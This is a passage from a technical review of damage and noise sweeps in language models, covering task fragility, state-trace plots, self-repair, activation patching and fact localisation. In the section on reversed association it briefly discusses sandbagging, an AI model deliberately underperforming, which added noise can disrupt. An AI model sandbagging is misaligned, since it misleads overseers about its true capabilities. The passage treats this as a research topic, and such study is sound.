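Wang and Bagci tested whether margins predict fragility in their sixteen-task study by measuring each task's average margin in the intact models, using the format in which the model chooses among candidates. Tasks with smaller margins failed earlier in every model, with rank correlations between 0.58 and 0.73. The margin explained a median of 63% of the variation in fragility between tasks, and it predicted fragility better than intact accuracy did in six of seven models. Matching two tasks on intact accuracy therefore doesn't make them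 equally robust, because both can start at 95% even if one has narrower margins than the other.

Margins differ within a subject as well as between subjects. Capitals had one of the four largest margins in every model and were among the last tasks to fail, but the MMLU knowledge questions were more fragile than the average task. Arithmetic became more fragile with every added number. Among the capitals that the intact model knew, those that appeared less often with their country in a large body of web text tended to fail first (median correlation 0.42). An experimenter could therefore find a "dissociation" between well-known and obscure capitals. They would be unlikely to conclude that the two depend on separate abilities, but more likely to draw that conclusion from the same pattern between capitals and addition.

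The margin is much less predictive for single questions. It hardly predicted which facts a model would lose to pruning or quantization when the model had to write the answers (correlations of 0.09 to 0.13). Whether a fact survived random damage was a far better predictor (0.58 to 0.71). The answer format may be part of the reason. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the margin predicted survival well when the model chose among candidates (0.55 to 0.66) but poorly when it wrote the answer (0.04 to 0.27).

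*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) reports a related result for a different disturbance, rewording MMLU questions. In Qwen3-32B, 193 of 2,394 reworded questions led to failures. A randomly chosen failure had a smaller original margin than a randomly chosen success about 87% of the time, compared with 79% in Gemma 4 31B. When the experimenters also used measurements of how far the rewording had shifted the model's internal vectors, they could distinguish the failure from the success in 95% of such pairs in Qwen and 91% in Gemma. In Qwen, those measurements helped little in the first half of the network and most around layer 54, but the improvement was spread over a band of late layers. The experimenters chose the layers after looking at results from all depths, so the 95% and 91% figures may be somewhat optimistic.

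### One dial for every task

The formula from the section on doses states the same idea for whole tasks:

c = exp(−n · h)

Here c is the chance-corrected score, h is the strength of the damage and n is the task's fragility. Damage varies only in h, and each task's score falls at its own rate as h increases. If noise in a component does only this, the component has no special connection with any task.

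Wang and Bagci fitted the formula separately for each model and kind of damage. It explained 87 to 95% of the variation in −log c for weight noise, zeroed weights and silenced neurons, 74 to 88% for the removal of random layers, and 70 to 93% for pruning and quantization. Every score falls as the dose rises, so any formula that predicts a general decline would explain much of this variation. In a harder test, each task and format had one fragility for all seven kinds of damage, and the formula still explained 72 to 82%.

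The margin model and the one-dial formula together imply how fragility should depend on the margin. In the margin model, survival depends only on the ratio m/σ, so a task with typical margin μ has a score that is some function of μ/σ. In the one-dial formula, −log c is a product of n, which depends only on the task, and h, which depends only on the damage. Taking logarithms again turns the product into a sum:

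log(−log c) = log n + log h

The left side must depend only on log μ − log σ, while the right side is one term for the task plus one for the damage. Only a straight line meets both conditions, which gives

n ∝ μ^(−β) and h ∝ σ^β

for some positive number β. If the strength of the damage grows with the variance of the disturbance, then β = 2, and a task with a third of the margin is nine times as fragile. Across the eight models, the median estimate of β was 1.95. The estimates for single models ran from 0.74 to 3.07, though, and this analysis used data that Wang and Bagci had already seen.

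The power law doesn't hold exactly when the disturbances are normal, as in the table above. In that table, addition is 6.7 times as fragile as capitals at σ = 2 (−log c is 0.96 for addition and 0.14 for capitals) but 2.7 times as fragile at σ = 4. An experimenter who compared this ratio between two components would see a large difference even though both only add noise. A test that uses only the order of the scores avoids this problem.

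### Ceilings and thresholds

Scoring answers only as right or wrong misses any change in the margin that doesn't cross zero. Suppose noise lowers the margin by 1 on two questions with two options each. On the first question, the margin falls from 3 to 2 and the model is still right, but on the second it falls from 0.5 to −0.5 and the model is now wrong.

A similar argument caused a dispute about large models, in which several abilities seemed to appear suddenly as the models grew. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the choice of metric. According to the summary in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they replotted such results with continuous metrics and found mostly smooth improvement. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) formalizes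 the mechanism. If a benchmark reports only how often a continuous score Z exceeds a threshold τ, a smooth change in Z can produce a sharp change in the reported result. In a sweep, Z is the margin after damage and τ is zero.

Later work found jumps that a change of metric doesn't remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam at many points in training. It measured accuracy, the probability of the correct choice, and the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities). All three began to improve only after the model's loss on its training text fell below a certain level. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise concludes that continuous metrics smooth some jumps but not others.

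In a sweep, a continuous score can show that a threshold caused a gap, but a gap that remains may still come from unequal difficulty. Because probabilities also have a ceiling, the same fall of 1 in the margin lowers the probability of the correct option from 95% to 88% on the first of the two questions above and from 62% to 38% on the second. Comparing margins avoids this ceiling, but we can't determine from the data whether a fall from 3 to 2 is the same amount of damage as a fall from 0.5 to −0.5.

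### Resource artefacts

Neuropsychologists met this problem before language-model researchers did. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* (Chater and Ganis, 1991) calls it a resource artefact, the term used in Tim Shallice's 1988 book, and explains that a damaged system working at half capacity may be good enough for one task but not for a more demanding one. For example, many people can walk normally but hardly run, because running puts more demand on the same legs, heart and lungs.

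Davies quotes an example that Karl Lashley found in rats. Destroying more than 15% of the cortex, anywhere in the cortex, seriously disturbed the rats' habit of running a complex maze, but they kept the habit of running a simpler maze after losing as much as 50%. A 30% lesion would therefore have produced a clean single dissociation between the two habits, even though both depended on the same tissue.

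Chater and Ganis point out that a resource artefact can't produce the reverse pattern. No injury to the legs, heart or lungs will leave a person able to run but not walk. This is why Teuber asked for a double dissociation. But researchers use that term for several patterns, some of which one process can produce. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argued that a single process can mimic both single and double dissociations, and proposed a stricter test called reversed association.

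### Patterns that one dial can produce

The graph suggested in the section on doses, which plots one task's score against the other's, is what psychologists call a state-trace plot. With capitals on the horizontal axis and addition on the vertical axis, the intact model is at the top right. If noise in every component affects the tasks only through one shared quantity, all the points lie on one curve that runs down and to the left. With the margins of 3 and 1 used earlier, the curve first drops steeply, because addition fails while capitals hold, and then bends to the left as capitals fail too.

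The table gives examples of chance-corrected scores, with the intact model at 100 on both tasks.

| Pattern | Noise in X: capitals, addition | Noise in Y: capitals, addition | Possible with one dial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y does more harm to both | 90, 80 | 50, 40 | Yes |
| Only addition suffers, and only in Y | 99, 97 | 97, 50 | Yes |
| X harms addition more, Y harms capitals more, and both scores are lower in Y | 100, 81 | 55, 72 | Yes |
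| From X to Y, capitals fall and addition rises | 90, 45 | 50, 85 | No |

The margin model can also produce the third pattern, which is a double dissociation by the definition used so far. Noise in X lowers addition by 19 points and leaves capitals unchanged, while noise in Y lowers capitals by 45 points and addition by 28. The model gives these scores if all the capitals have a margin of 3, 30% of the additions are hard, with a margin of 0.5, and the other 70% are easy, with a margin of 10. Noise with σ = 1 in X then spoils many of the hard additions and almost no capitals. Noise with σ = 4 in Y spoils nearly all the hard additions, many of the capitals and very few of the easy additions.

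In the last pattern, the two scores move in opposite directions between X and Y. One dial can't produce this if more noise always means lower scores, because whichever of X and Y has the higher setting would score lower on both tasks. In the invented table at the start, the capitals score rises from 41% to 94% between the layer 8 row and the layer 17 row, while the addition score falls from 90% to 47%.

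But noise doesn't always lower scores, as the sandbagging experiments showed. If it steadily improved one task and harmed the other, a single underlying variable could produce a crossing. Dunn and Kirsner's reversed association rules out that explanation by requiring two comparisons, one in which both scores change in the same direction and one in which they change in opposite directions. Kadlec and van Rooij's *Beyond Existence* explains why this works. If each score only rises or only falls as the variable increases, the two scores must always move together or always move oppositely, so a single variable can't produce both patterns. A sweep usually supplies the first comparison, because both scores are lower in some damaged version of the model than in the intact one, and a crossing between two components supplies the second.

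The crossing must be larger than the error on both tasks. When Wang and Bagci repeated the same kind of random damage at the same dose with a new seed, accuracy on a task typically changed by about 12 points. A sweep over 64 components also contains 2,016 pairs, so with few seeds some pairs will cross by chance. The comparison also needs several doses. If all the scores for Y are lower than all the scores for X, you can't tell from the graph whether the points lie on one curve or two. *State-Trace Analysis* (Yeates, Wills and colleagues, 2014) lists this lack of overlap among the outcomes that permit no conclusion.

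Ashby and Bamber (2022) write in *State trace analysis* that a single rising curve rules out a double dissociation, by which they mean a crossing, but provides no information about single dissociations. A component could therefore serve only addition even if no crossing appears, because its points could fall on the same curve as those of a component that only passes on noise.

### What a crossing leaves open

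A reliable crossing shows that noise in X and noise in Y differ in more than strength, but not that the two tasks use separate mechanisms. Kadlec and van Rooij give an example with two processes, p₁ and p₂, where one task's score depends on their sum and p₂ = −(p₁)². Only p₁ can vary independently, but the score p₁ − (p₁)² rises until p₁ reaches 0.5 and then falls. Plotting this score against the score on a second task that only rises with p₁ gives a reversed association. Something like this could happen in a sandbagging model. A little noise may disrupt the underperformance and raise the arithmetic score, and more noise then destroys the arithmetic, while performance on an unrelated task gets steadily worse.

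Yeates and colleagues found that even one conventional network can give two curves. They trained small recurrent networks on two kinds of sequence and changed only the learning rate, from 0.15 to 0.4. The scores at the two rates lay on different curves, although the change added no second system to the network. Adding the learning rate to a straight-line fit raised the share of variation it explained from 94.6% to 98.1%. The same change in learning rate produced only one curve in their simpler network, which had a single layer of learned connections.

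The reason, according to Ashby and Bamber, is that the plot shows how many parameters vary between conditions, but not how many systems those parameters belong to. They prove that a model with one system and a model with several can produce exactly the same points on any plot without horizontal or vertical stretches. A perfectly horizontal stretch, where performance changes on one task but not on the other, would count against a single system by their definition. But it takes a very large sample to distinguish no change from a very small one.

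Psychologists have still used the plots to argue about real systems. *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology* (2019) used them to re-examine published dissociations and concluded that the evidence for two systems of category learning is weaker than it had seemed. Ashby and Bamber dispute that conclusion, arguing that the plots can't settle whether there are two systems.

In language models, two perturbations can produce a crossing even when they are applied in the same place. Vardhan and Teja found one between changes of length and changes of direction in the same eight layers. A sweep may show the same crossing if noise in two components happens to disturb the residual stream in different ways, whatever the components normally do.

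Separate lesion sites don't guarantee separate mechanisms either. Chater and Ganis examined every lesion of a small electronic memory circuit made of seven logic gates. In one mode, the circuit repeats each symbol it receives, and in the other it holds one symbol and ignores the rest. One group of gates lets the input through or blocks it, another group stores the current value, and both tasks use both groups. Yet five lesions abolished only repetition, nine abolished only holding, and sixteen abolished both. Someone who saw only these results would naturally, but wrongly, conclude that the circuit has one part for repeating and another for holding.

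### Location after allowing for difficulty

An experimenter can allow for difficulty by predicting each task's score as if the noise did one overall level of damage, h, and comparing the predictions with the measured scores. Suppose capitals have a fragility of 0.5 and addition a fragility of 2, estimated from noise spread over the whole model. The experimenter then adds noise to one component and estimates from a few other tasks that h is 0.4. The formula exp(−fragility × h) predicts chance-corrected scores of 82% for capitals and 45% for addition. If the measured scores are 80% and 47%, difficulty explains the whole dissociation. If capitals fall to 40% and addition stays at 85%, difficulty explains none of it.

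Wang and Bagci made predictions of this kind for pruned and quantized models, using four tasks to estimate h and twelve others to test the predictions. The typical error was 11 to 12 points of accuracy, compared with 20 to 21 when they assumed that every task loses the same share of its score. The difference between two seeds is about as large as the smaller error, so a departure of that size from the prediction in a sweep would mean little.

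Wang and Bagci's main finding seems to suggest that there would be few departures from a model's usual order of task failure. Within a model, tasks failed in nearly the same order under any two kinds of random damage, with a median correlation of 0.90 between the tasks' fragilities. Silencing random neurons damages only the MLP blocks, while noise in all the weight matrices damages attention too, so one might expect the orders to differ if some tasks relied mainly on attention and others on the MLP blocks. The order under pruning and quantization was also similar to the same model's order under random damage (median correlation 0.875, or 0.73 without the three most robust tasks and the most fragile one). Wang and Bagci conclude that what a model loses first depends on what it has learned and how it must answer, and that the damage only determines how quickly the losses occur.

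This evidence doesn't extend to single components, because damage spread over the whole model hits every component every time. If addition depended entirely on one attention block and capitals on one MLP block, each task would still have its own rate of decline under whole-model noise, and the tasks could decline in the same order for every seed. Removing random layers is closer to a test of location, but Wang and Bagci averaged the results over three random choices of layers, which blurs any effect of position. The one-dial formula fitted layer removal worse than the other random kinds of damage, as we would expect if it matters which layers are missing.

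Wang and Bagci planned a direct test. They removed the consecutive layers just before the last one, and predicted that the order in which tasks failed would match the order under noise less closely than the orders under different kinds of random damage match one another. They required results from at least five models, but only three had enough measurable tasks.

| Model | Agreement of late-layer removal with noise | Agreement among random kinds of damage |
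|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.04 | 0.90 |

They list the test as failed, but the results from all three models suggest that location does make a difference. In Qwen, the order in which tasks failed after late-layer removal was unrelated to the order under noise. This evidence is still too weak to rely on. Even with all 16 tasks, a correlation of 0.54 has a 95% interval from about 0.06 to 0.82. Removing a fixed set of layers also involves no random draw to average over, and two kinds of random damage agree less when each has only one seed (0.78).

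The shared order also did not hold for longer answers. Wang and Bagci tested worked maths problems, programming, instruction following and function calling in four models, using both noise and pruning. They counted a task as keeping its place if its rank among all the tasks and formats differed by no more than 25 percentile points between noise and pruning. Only 10 of the 16 combinations of task and model (62.5%) did so, short of the 75% they had required. Worked maths became more fragile under pruning in three of the four models, while instruction following stayed among the most robust tasks throughout. So for some tasks, the kind of damage matters as well as the amount. Because both kinds covered the whole model, this result doesn't show whether the location of the damage matters too.

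Roll and colleagues' comparison of attention and MLP lesions is more direct evidence that the location of damage matters, but the average difference they found was small, and it was in styles of error rather than separate abilities. A stronger test would add noise to one component at a time, at several levels, and check whether the score on any short-answer task differs from the predicted score by more than scores vary between seeds.

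## Why damage to one component does not locate a capability

Suppose noise in the MLP block of layer 8 makes a model fail questions about capital cities, the answers are marked correctly, and the drop in accuracy is far larger than the difficulty of the questions predicts. The model's answers then depend on that block in some way, but the block may not store any capitals. Even if it does, a dozen other blocks may store them too, and noise in any one of those may have done no visible harm because the model could rely on the rest.

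### Backups and self-repair

Suppose either of two components, A and B, can raise the log-probability of the right answer by 4, and the answer margin without them is −3. Both may contribute all the time, or B may contribute only when A fails.

| Damaged | Margin if both always contribute | Margin if B only replaces A | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 1 | Right |
| A | 1 | 1 | Right |
| B | 1 | 1 | Right |
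| A and B | −3 | −3 | Wrong |

A sweep that counts right answers shows no loss for A or for B, although the model can't answer without them. Measuring the margin exposes the first arrangement, where damage to A lowers it from 5 to 1, but not the second. To find a true backup, the experimenter has to damage both components at once and compare the result with the separate effects:

I = Δ(A and B) − Δ(A) − Δ(B)

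Here Δ is the fall in the margin. The interaction is 8 − 4 − 4 = 0 when both components always contribute, and 4 − 0 − 0 = 4 when B is a backup. Finding every backup of this kind requires testing every pair. If three components can each replace the others, the search must extend to triples, and a model with 64 components has 41,664 of them.

Backups can make a widespread capability look local. If ten blocks store facts about capital cities and nine of them have backups, a sweep that damages one block at a time will show a drop in performance only for the tenth.

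Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, derives an exact expression for the interaction between components in two different layers. Let s(t, u) be the margin after removing a share t of A's contribution and a share u of B's. Then

I = −∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ (∂²s/∂t∂u) dt du

The derivative measures how much a little more damage to A changes the effect of a little more damage to B. It is zero everywhere if the two contributions add up. In small four-layer transformers trained on an artificial task, Khemais edited several layers at once and found that the effect on the margin differed from the sum of the separate effects by a median of 0.59. Khemais also tested three pairs of an MLP block and an attention head in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a pretrained model. (An attention block contains several heads, which work in parallel, each with its own share of the block's matrices.) The interaction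 was 7%, 12% and 33% of the sum of the two separate effects. Khemais found no rule that predicts whether two lesions together do more or less harm than the sum of their separate effects.

Self-repair is a more active form of redundancy, in which later components change their output after damage and make up part of the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled attention layers while a language model recalled facts, and found that another layer compensated. They also found that late MLP blocks reduce the probability of the most likely token. This can repair damage, because when an earlier block contributes less to that token, the late blocks push it down less. The compensation surprised them because it also appeared in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so would give the network an obvious reason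 to develop backups.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, disabled single attention heads in several families of models and measured the effect on ordinary text. The rest of the model often compensated for the disabled head, though incompletely, and the amount varied so much between prompts that it sometimes overcorrected. They traced part of this self-repair to the final normalisation step, which could restore up to 30% of a head's direct effect.

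Normalisation can cause some self-repair after a head is zeroed, even if no other component changes its output. Suppose the final vector has length 5 and is the sum of the head's output, of length 3, and everything else, which is perpendicular to it and has length 4. The head's output points towards the right answer by 1 unit and the rest by 2 units. After rescaling to length 1, the support for the right answer is 3/5, or 0.6. Without the head, it would be 2/5, or 0.4, if the scale stayed the same. But the remaining vector has length 4, so the support is 2/4, or 0.5, which restores half of the loss. Noise would usually lengthen the vector instead, so measurements of self-repair after zeroing may overstate the repair in a noise sweep.

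Models can also undo a change by working out the lost information again from the input text. In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, Mazaheri (2026) gave Qwen3.6-27B a passage and a table that assigned a letter to each of four languages, and asked for the letter of the passage's language. Mazaheri then overwrote the vectors at the last few token positions with vectors from a run on a passage in another language. When the vectors were overwritten at layer 33 of 64, no trace of the new language remained in a later group of layers. About half of the effect survived from layer 36, and nearly all of it from layer 39. Mazaheri considers it most likely that later layers can still read the original passage and identify its language again, though the experiments do not rule out other explanations. Weight noise in a block makes this kind of repair harder because it affects every position, including those of the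 passage.

Redundancy and self-repair mostly hide components that matter, so they give little reason to doubt a large loss that a sweep did find. If accuracy on capital cities collapses when noise is added to a block, despite any repair, the model depends on that block at least that much. Redundancy and self-repair give much more reason to doubt that only this block matters, which a localisation claim usually includes.

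### Supplying a task and performing it

In the invented table at the start, noise in the attention block of layer 17 halves the addition score and leaves the capitals score almost unchanged. The block may add the numbers, or it may bring the digits of the second number to the position where the model writes its answer, and later MLP blocks may do the adding. Both explanations predict the same scores on these two tasks, but they predict different scores on a task such as repeating the second number, which requires the digits but no addition.

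Mazaheri's task shows this division of labour in a real model. To find the right letter, the model has to identify the language, bring that information to the final positions and look up the letter in the table. Mazaheri tracked the language through the network with a lens, which converts a layer's vector into a ranking of words. Attention carried most of the language information. Inserting only the output of layer 39's attention block from a run on another language affected the ranking 85% as much as inserting the whole vector. None of the MLP outputs Mazaheri tested in the surrounding layers contributed positively.

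The amount carried also depended on the question. When Mazaheri kept the same passage and table but asked whether the passage contained a question mark, layer 39's attention block had about a sixteenth as much effect on the ranking. Damaging this block might well harm the lookup task and spare the punctuation task, even though the block supplies the language and does not perform the lookup.

A component can also serve several tasks, and the experimenter may have tested only one. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of Qwen3-4B that determine whether it prefers a small reward soon or a large one later. Using four methods, they identified layers 17 to 35, more than half of the model's 36 layers, and concluded that temporal preference is localisable. The attention block of layer 24 ranked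 high with every method except probing, but it also seemed to matter when the model only had to classify a time horizon as short or long, without choosing a reward. It may handle information about time for any task that needs it. Rios-Sialer and colleagues could also use layers 19 to 31 to predict how reliable a chain of reasoning had been so far, which is unrelated to time, with over 95% accuracy.

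For monitoring, it may not matter whether a component supplies information about a task or performs the task. For example, someone could track a model's information about the language of a text at the point where attention supplies it.

### Upsetting the layers downstream

The faulty update from a noised block may cause a loss by itself, as the comparison of replacement values in Mistral suggested. Results from an attempt to improve models suggest that this disruption can harm some tasks more than others, so a selective loss does not necessarily point to a missing function.

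Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, trained adapters to help models solve maths problems that contained typos and similar errors. An adapter is a small set of extra weights, trained while the original weights stay fixed. Each adapter covered about five neighbouring layers. Adapters in the middle of the network lowered accuracy on the problems with errors, by up to 5.3 points in Phi-3.5, 6.4 in Llama 3 8B and 7.8 in Qwen2.5 7B.

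Even on text without errors, the models' internal vectors changed at every layer above the adapter. The total change was largest for the lowest adapters because they had the most layers above them. Labiosa and colleagues call this cascade disruption.

The harm was also selective. On MMLU, where the model only chooses an option, the largest reliable loss was 1.8 points. Labiosa and colleagues suggest that the disruption builds up with every token the model writes, so it harms a long worked solution more than a single-letter answer. They did not test answers of intermediate length. If they are right, a sweep could find that damaging a middle layer harms maths but spares general knowledge, even if that layer has no special role in maths.

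Poor training may explain some of this harm. In Mistral 7B, the adapters lowered accuracy by 4.3 to 19.4 points, but when Labiosa and colleagues retrained one of them with a lower learning rate, it no longer lowered accuracy. For this reason, they did not count Mistral's results.

General disruption is unlikely to explain a drop on one task when accuracy on another rises. Mazaheri replaced the vector at layer 39 with its average over other examples of the same kind, which keeps it close to its usual range. Accuracy at naming the passage's language fell from 98% to 38%, while accuracy on the question-mark task rose by 8 points. Setting the output of layer 39's MLP block to zero lowered accuracy on the question-mark task by 22 points without lowering accuracy on the language tasks. These results have the form of a double dissociation within one layer, but they don't show that the MLP block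 detects question marks. The question-mark task has yes/no answers, so a shift towards one of them could explain the loss.

### Breaking a capability and restoring it

A sweep tests whether a model can do a task without a component, not whether the component is enough to produce the answer. Researchers usually study sufficiency with activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of the model into another. One run uses a clean prompt, which the model answers correctly, and the other uses a corrupted version, which it gets wrong. Copying a component's corrupted output into the clean run is called noising, and copying its clean output into the corrupted run is called denoising or restoring.

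The two directions can give opposite answers. Suppose again that the corruption affects two components, A and B.

| Arrangement | Corrupt A in the clean run | Restore A in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| The answer needs both A and B | Answer lost | Answer still wrong |
| Either A or B is enough | Answer survives | Answer restored |

A is necessary but not sufficient in the first arrangement, and sufficient but not necessary in the second. Even there, it is sufficient only in a limited sense, because the restored component still relies on every part of the model that the corruption did not change.

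Zeroing a component and patching it also have different effects on the score, so neither experiment can replace the other. Khemais explains this for a model in which contributions add up. Suppose a component adds c₁ to the score for an answer on one prompt and c₂ on another. Copying its output from the first prompt into the second changes the second prompt's score by c₁ − c₂, while zeroing it there changes the score by −c₂. If a head adds 3 on both prompts, patching it has no effect, but zeroing it lowers the score by 3. If it adds 3 on the first prompt and nothing on the second, patching it raises the score by 3, but zeroing it has no effect.

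Khemais then compared the two in Qwen2.5-1.5B, using sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other and the model has to name the recipient. For each of five pairs of names, Khemais searched all 336 heads and 28 MLP blocks and selected up to six components whose clean outputs best restored the right answer. Restoring them recovered at least 96% of the difference between the two prompts for four of the pairs and 67% for the fifth.

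Khemais next set the same six components to zero. If they had carried the whole distinction between the two prompts, the model would then have treated both prompts alike. But for Anna and Mike, 76% of the difference remained, even though restoring the components had recovered all of it. For the other pairs, between 17% and 40% remained. Khemais describes the results as mixed, and five pairs of names are too few to show how often such mismatches occur. Still, someone who saw only the patching result for Anna and Mike would greatly overestimate how much the model needs these components.

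Mazaheri found a different mismatch. Overwriting the whole residual stream at layer 39 with vectors from another passage made the model choose the letter for that passage's language in 29 of 80 cases. Overwriting only the attention block's output did so in one case, and overwriting only the output of its most important head did so in none. Yet all three interventions had almost the same effect on the lens's ranking of languages, so measuring only the ranking would have made the head seem nearly as influential as the whole stream.

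Replacing more components at once still had far less effect than overwriting the stream. Mazaheri replaced the outputs of all 14 attention and MLP blocks from layer 36 to layer 42 and compared how often the model chose the predicted letter with how often it chose each of the other wrong letters. The difference was 2.5 points, within the range of chance, compared with 42.5 points for overwriting the stream at layer 42. The 14 outputs may not fit together in a stream that still holds the original passage's information. Mazaheri concludes that attention's transfer of the language is necessary but not sufficient for the answer.

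### Three maps of the same failure

Labiosa and colleagues asked which layers are responsible when typos make a model fail a maths problem it can otherwise solve. They measured how far the typos moved each layer's average vector, using one minus the cosine of the angle between the clean and disturbed versions. They also copied each layer's clean vectors into the disturbed run and counted how many failed problems the model then solved. As a third measure, they used the adapters to find where a trained correction helps.

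In Phi-3.5 and Llama 3, the two models in which patching worked reliably, restoring clean vectors tended to help least in the layers that the typos disturbed most. The correlations between these two measures across layers ranged from −0.72 to −0.88. Restoration worked best in early layers, up to about layer 8. But the vectors for problems the model went on to fail and those for problems it solved differed most in late layers, from 28 to 32 in Phi-3.5.

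These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Neighbouring layers have similar values, so each model's 32 layers amount to only three to five independent observations. In Llama 3, the disturbance grows with depth while the benefit of restoration shrinks, and any two steady trends in opposite directions give a strong negative correlation. The result for Phi-3.5 is puzzling because Labiosa and colleagues describe both the disturbance and the benefit of restoration as largest in its early layers, which should make the correlation positive.

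They also write that the layers these diagnostics picked out were the worst places for adapters, but their results only partly support this. In Phi-3.5, adapters in layers 0 to 9, which include the region where restoration worked best, caused a loss of only 0.9 to 1.4 points. The 5.3-point loss came from adapters in a group of higher layers.

The comparison does show that a good place to restore a value may be a bad place to add an adapter. In all three models, the only adapters that did not lower accuracy were in the later layers, and the best gain was 1.1 points. Labiosa and colleagues offer the sensible explanation that patching supplies the right vector for one input, while an adapter has to apply one learned rule to every input, and its mistakes in an early layer pass through the rest of the network.

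### Finding a fact and editing it

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues reasoned that the layer that stores a fact would be the natural place to change it. To find that layer, they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added noise to the vectors for the subject of a sentence, such as the name of a building, until the model no longer gave the right city. Then they restored the clean values at one layer and position at a time to see which restorations brought back the right answer. The results pointed to MLP blocks in the early and middle layers, and editing the weights there changed the model's answers.

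In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues found that the strength of the tracing result at a layer did not predict how well an edit at that layer would work for a given fact. In one variant of the editing task, tracing had some predictive value, but knowing which layer was edited predicted success far better. Successful edits therefore don't confirm that tracing has found where the model stores a fact, because an edit can override the fact from somewhere else in the model.

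Localisation can still be useful for editing despite this result, because changing an answer is easier than removing the knowledge behind it. Guo, Syed and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) that the kind of localisation matters. They edited the components that seem to look up a fact, rather than those that causal tracing or similar methods selected by their effect on the output. Their edits held up better when the question took a different form, and it was harder to retrain the models to give the old answer.

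Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, checked their localisation methods against a known answer. They trained four 12-layer language models on classification tasks in which 15% of the examples had wrong labels, so the models had to memorise those examples. In a control experiment, they let the task with wrong labels change only two layers, for instance 6 and 7, and then tried to find those layers. Swapping layers with a model trained on the correct labels found them almost every time, as did resetting and retraining layers. With probes or gradients, the top-ranked layer was one of the right two in just over 60% of cases, compared with 17% for guessing.

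When all the layers could learn the wrong labels, swapping or retraining any single layer usually made the model forget fewer than 15% of those labels. In the two tasks that Dankers and Titov examined most closely, they had to change between seven and ten of the model's 12 layers before it forgot all the wrong labels. Early layers generally mattered more, but how much more depended on the task.

This is good evidence that the memories were spread out, because the same methods found memories that were confined to two layers. General disruption is also unlikely to explain the results, since swapping layers caused errors on only 0.3% of the correctly labelled examples. But the models were small, and memorising a wrong label in a classification task may differ from learning a fact during pretraining. Dankers and Titov warn that a local edit may change a model's output without erasing the information,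 which matters most when the information is personal.

Reading a preference from a model and changing it can also work best at different layers. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that layer 26 gave the most accurate predictions (99.2%) of whether Qwen3-4B would favour the short or the long term. But adding a vector to the residual stream to push the model towards long-term answers worked best at layers 19 to 22, and the effect dropped sharply from layer 23. At layer 22, adding the vector multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4.

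### Double dissociations without modules

Damage in one place can impair one task more than another, and damage elsewhere can do the reverse, without either place being a module for one of the tasks. The memory circuit that Chater and Ganis lesioned is one example. David Plaut gave another in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995), using a neural network that reads words aloud by way of their meaning. Damage to the connections from spelling to meaning impaired abstract words such as "truth" more than concrete ones such as "chair". Severe damage to a second set of connections impaired concrete words more.

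The two sets of connections had different functions, but neither was dedicated to reading concrete words or abstract words. The second set cleaned up a rough first guess at a word's meaning by pulling it towards the nearest meaning the network had learned. Concrete words benefited more from this because they had more features of meaning in this network. Plaut also found that lesions of the same size had different effects depending on which connections they hit.

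In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording carried out a lesion study on a chip that people understand completely. They simulated the 6502, used in early home computers and game consoles, disabled its roughly 3,500 transistors one at a time, and checked whether it could still start each of three video games. Disabling 1,565 of the transistors made no difference, and disabling 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game, because the transistors form circuits for simple operations, such as adding binary digits, and the games differ in which operations they need. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that one of them is a "Donkey Kong transistor".

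Critics can fairly reply that a microprocessor is a poor model of a trained network, since engineers designed it and gave it little redundancy. The choice of tasks was also part of the problem. Jonas and Kording might have learned more about the chip's design if they had tested how lesions affected individual machine instructions instead of whole games. A sweep of a language model can have the same problem, because "answering questions about capitals" may be as far from the model's basic operations as a video game is from binary addition. But nobody has a complete list of a language model's basic operations from which to choose better tasks.

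### Locations in other training runs

A component can matter in one model and have no counterpart in another that does the same tasks equally well. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small language models of 26 designs, with two to 12 layers. They trained 50 copies of most designs and five copies of the largest, and copies of the same design differed only in their random starting point. For each attention head, they found the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of each other copy, then averaged these similarities over all the other copies.

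In an eight-layer model, the average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer but 0.70 in the fifth. Heads in the middle layers were generally the hardest to match, and the drop in similarity was larger in deeper models. Training with AdamW, an optimizer that keeps weights from growing too large, made the heads more alike across copies without noticeably changing the models' performance.

Part of the dip may come from how Bali and colleagues measured stability. They also found that heads within an early or late layer tend to resemble each other, while heads in the middle layers are more distinctive. A close match for a head is easier to find when all the candidates look alike, even if none of them has exactly the same function.

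A sweep's finding about a region of the network may carry over to a retrained model even when a finding about a single head does not. When Bali and colleagues allowed matches from any layer, most heads still matched best with one at the same or a similar depth. The residual stream was also much more consistent across copies than individual heads were. Neither result shows whether a sweep's finding is true of the model it was made in.

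Within a single model, the choice of examples can matter almost as much. Mazaheri ran one patching experiment four times, each with a different random pairing of test passages and source passages. Between 15 and 23 of 42 components had significant effects each time, but only 14 did in all four. Most of the unstable results were small effects of individual heads.

### Heads that passed several tests

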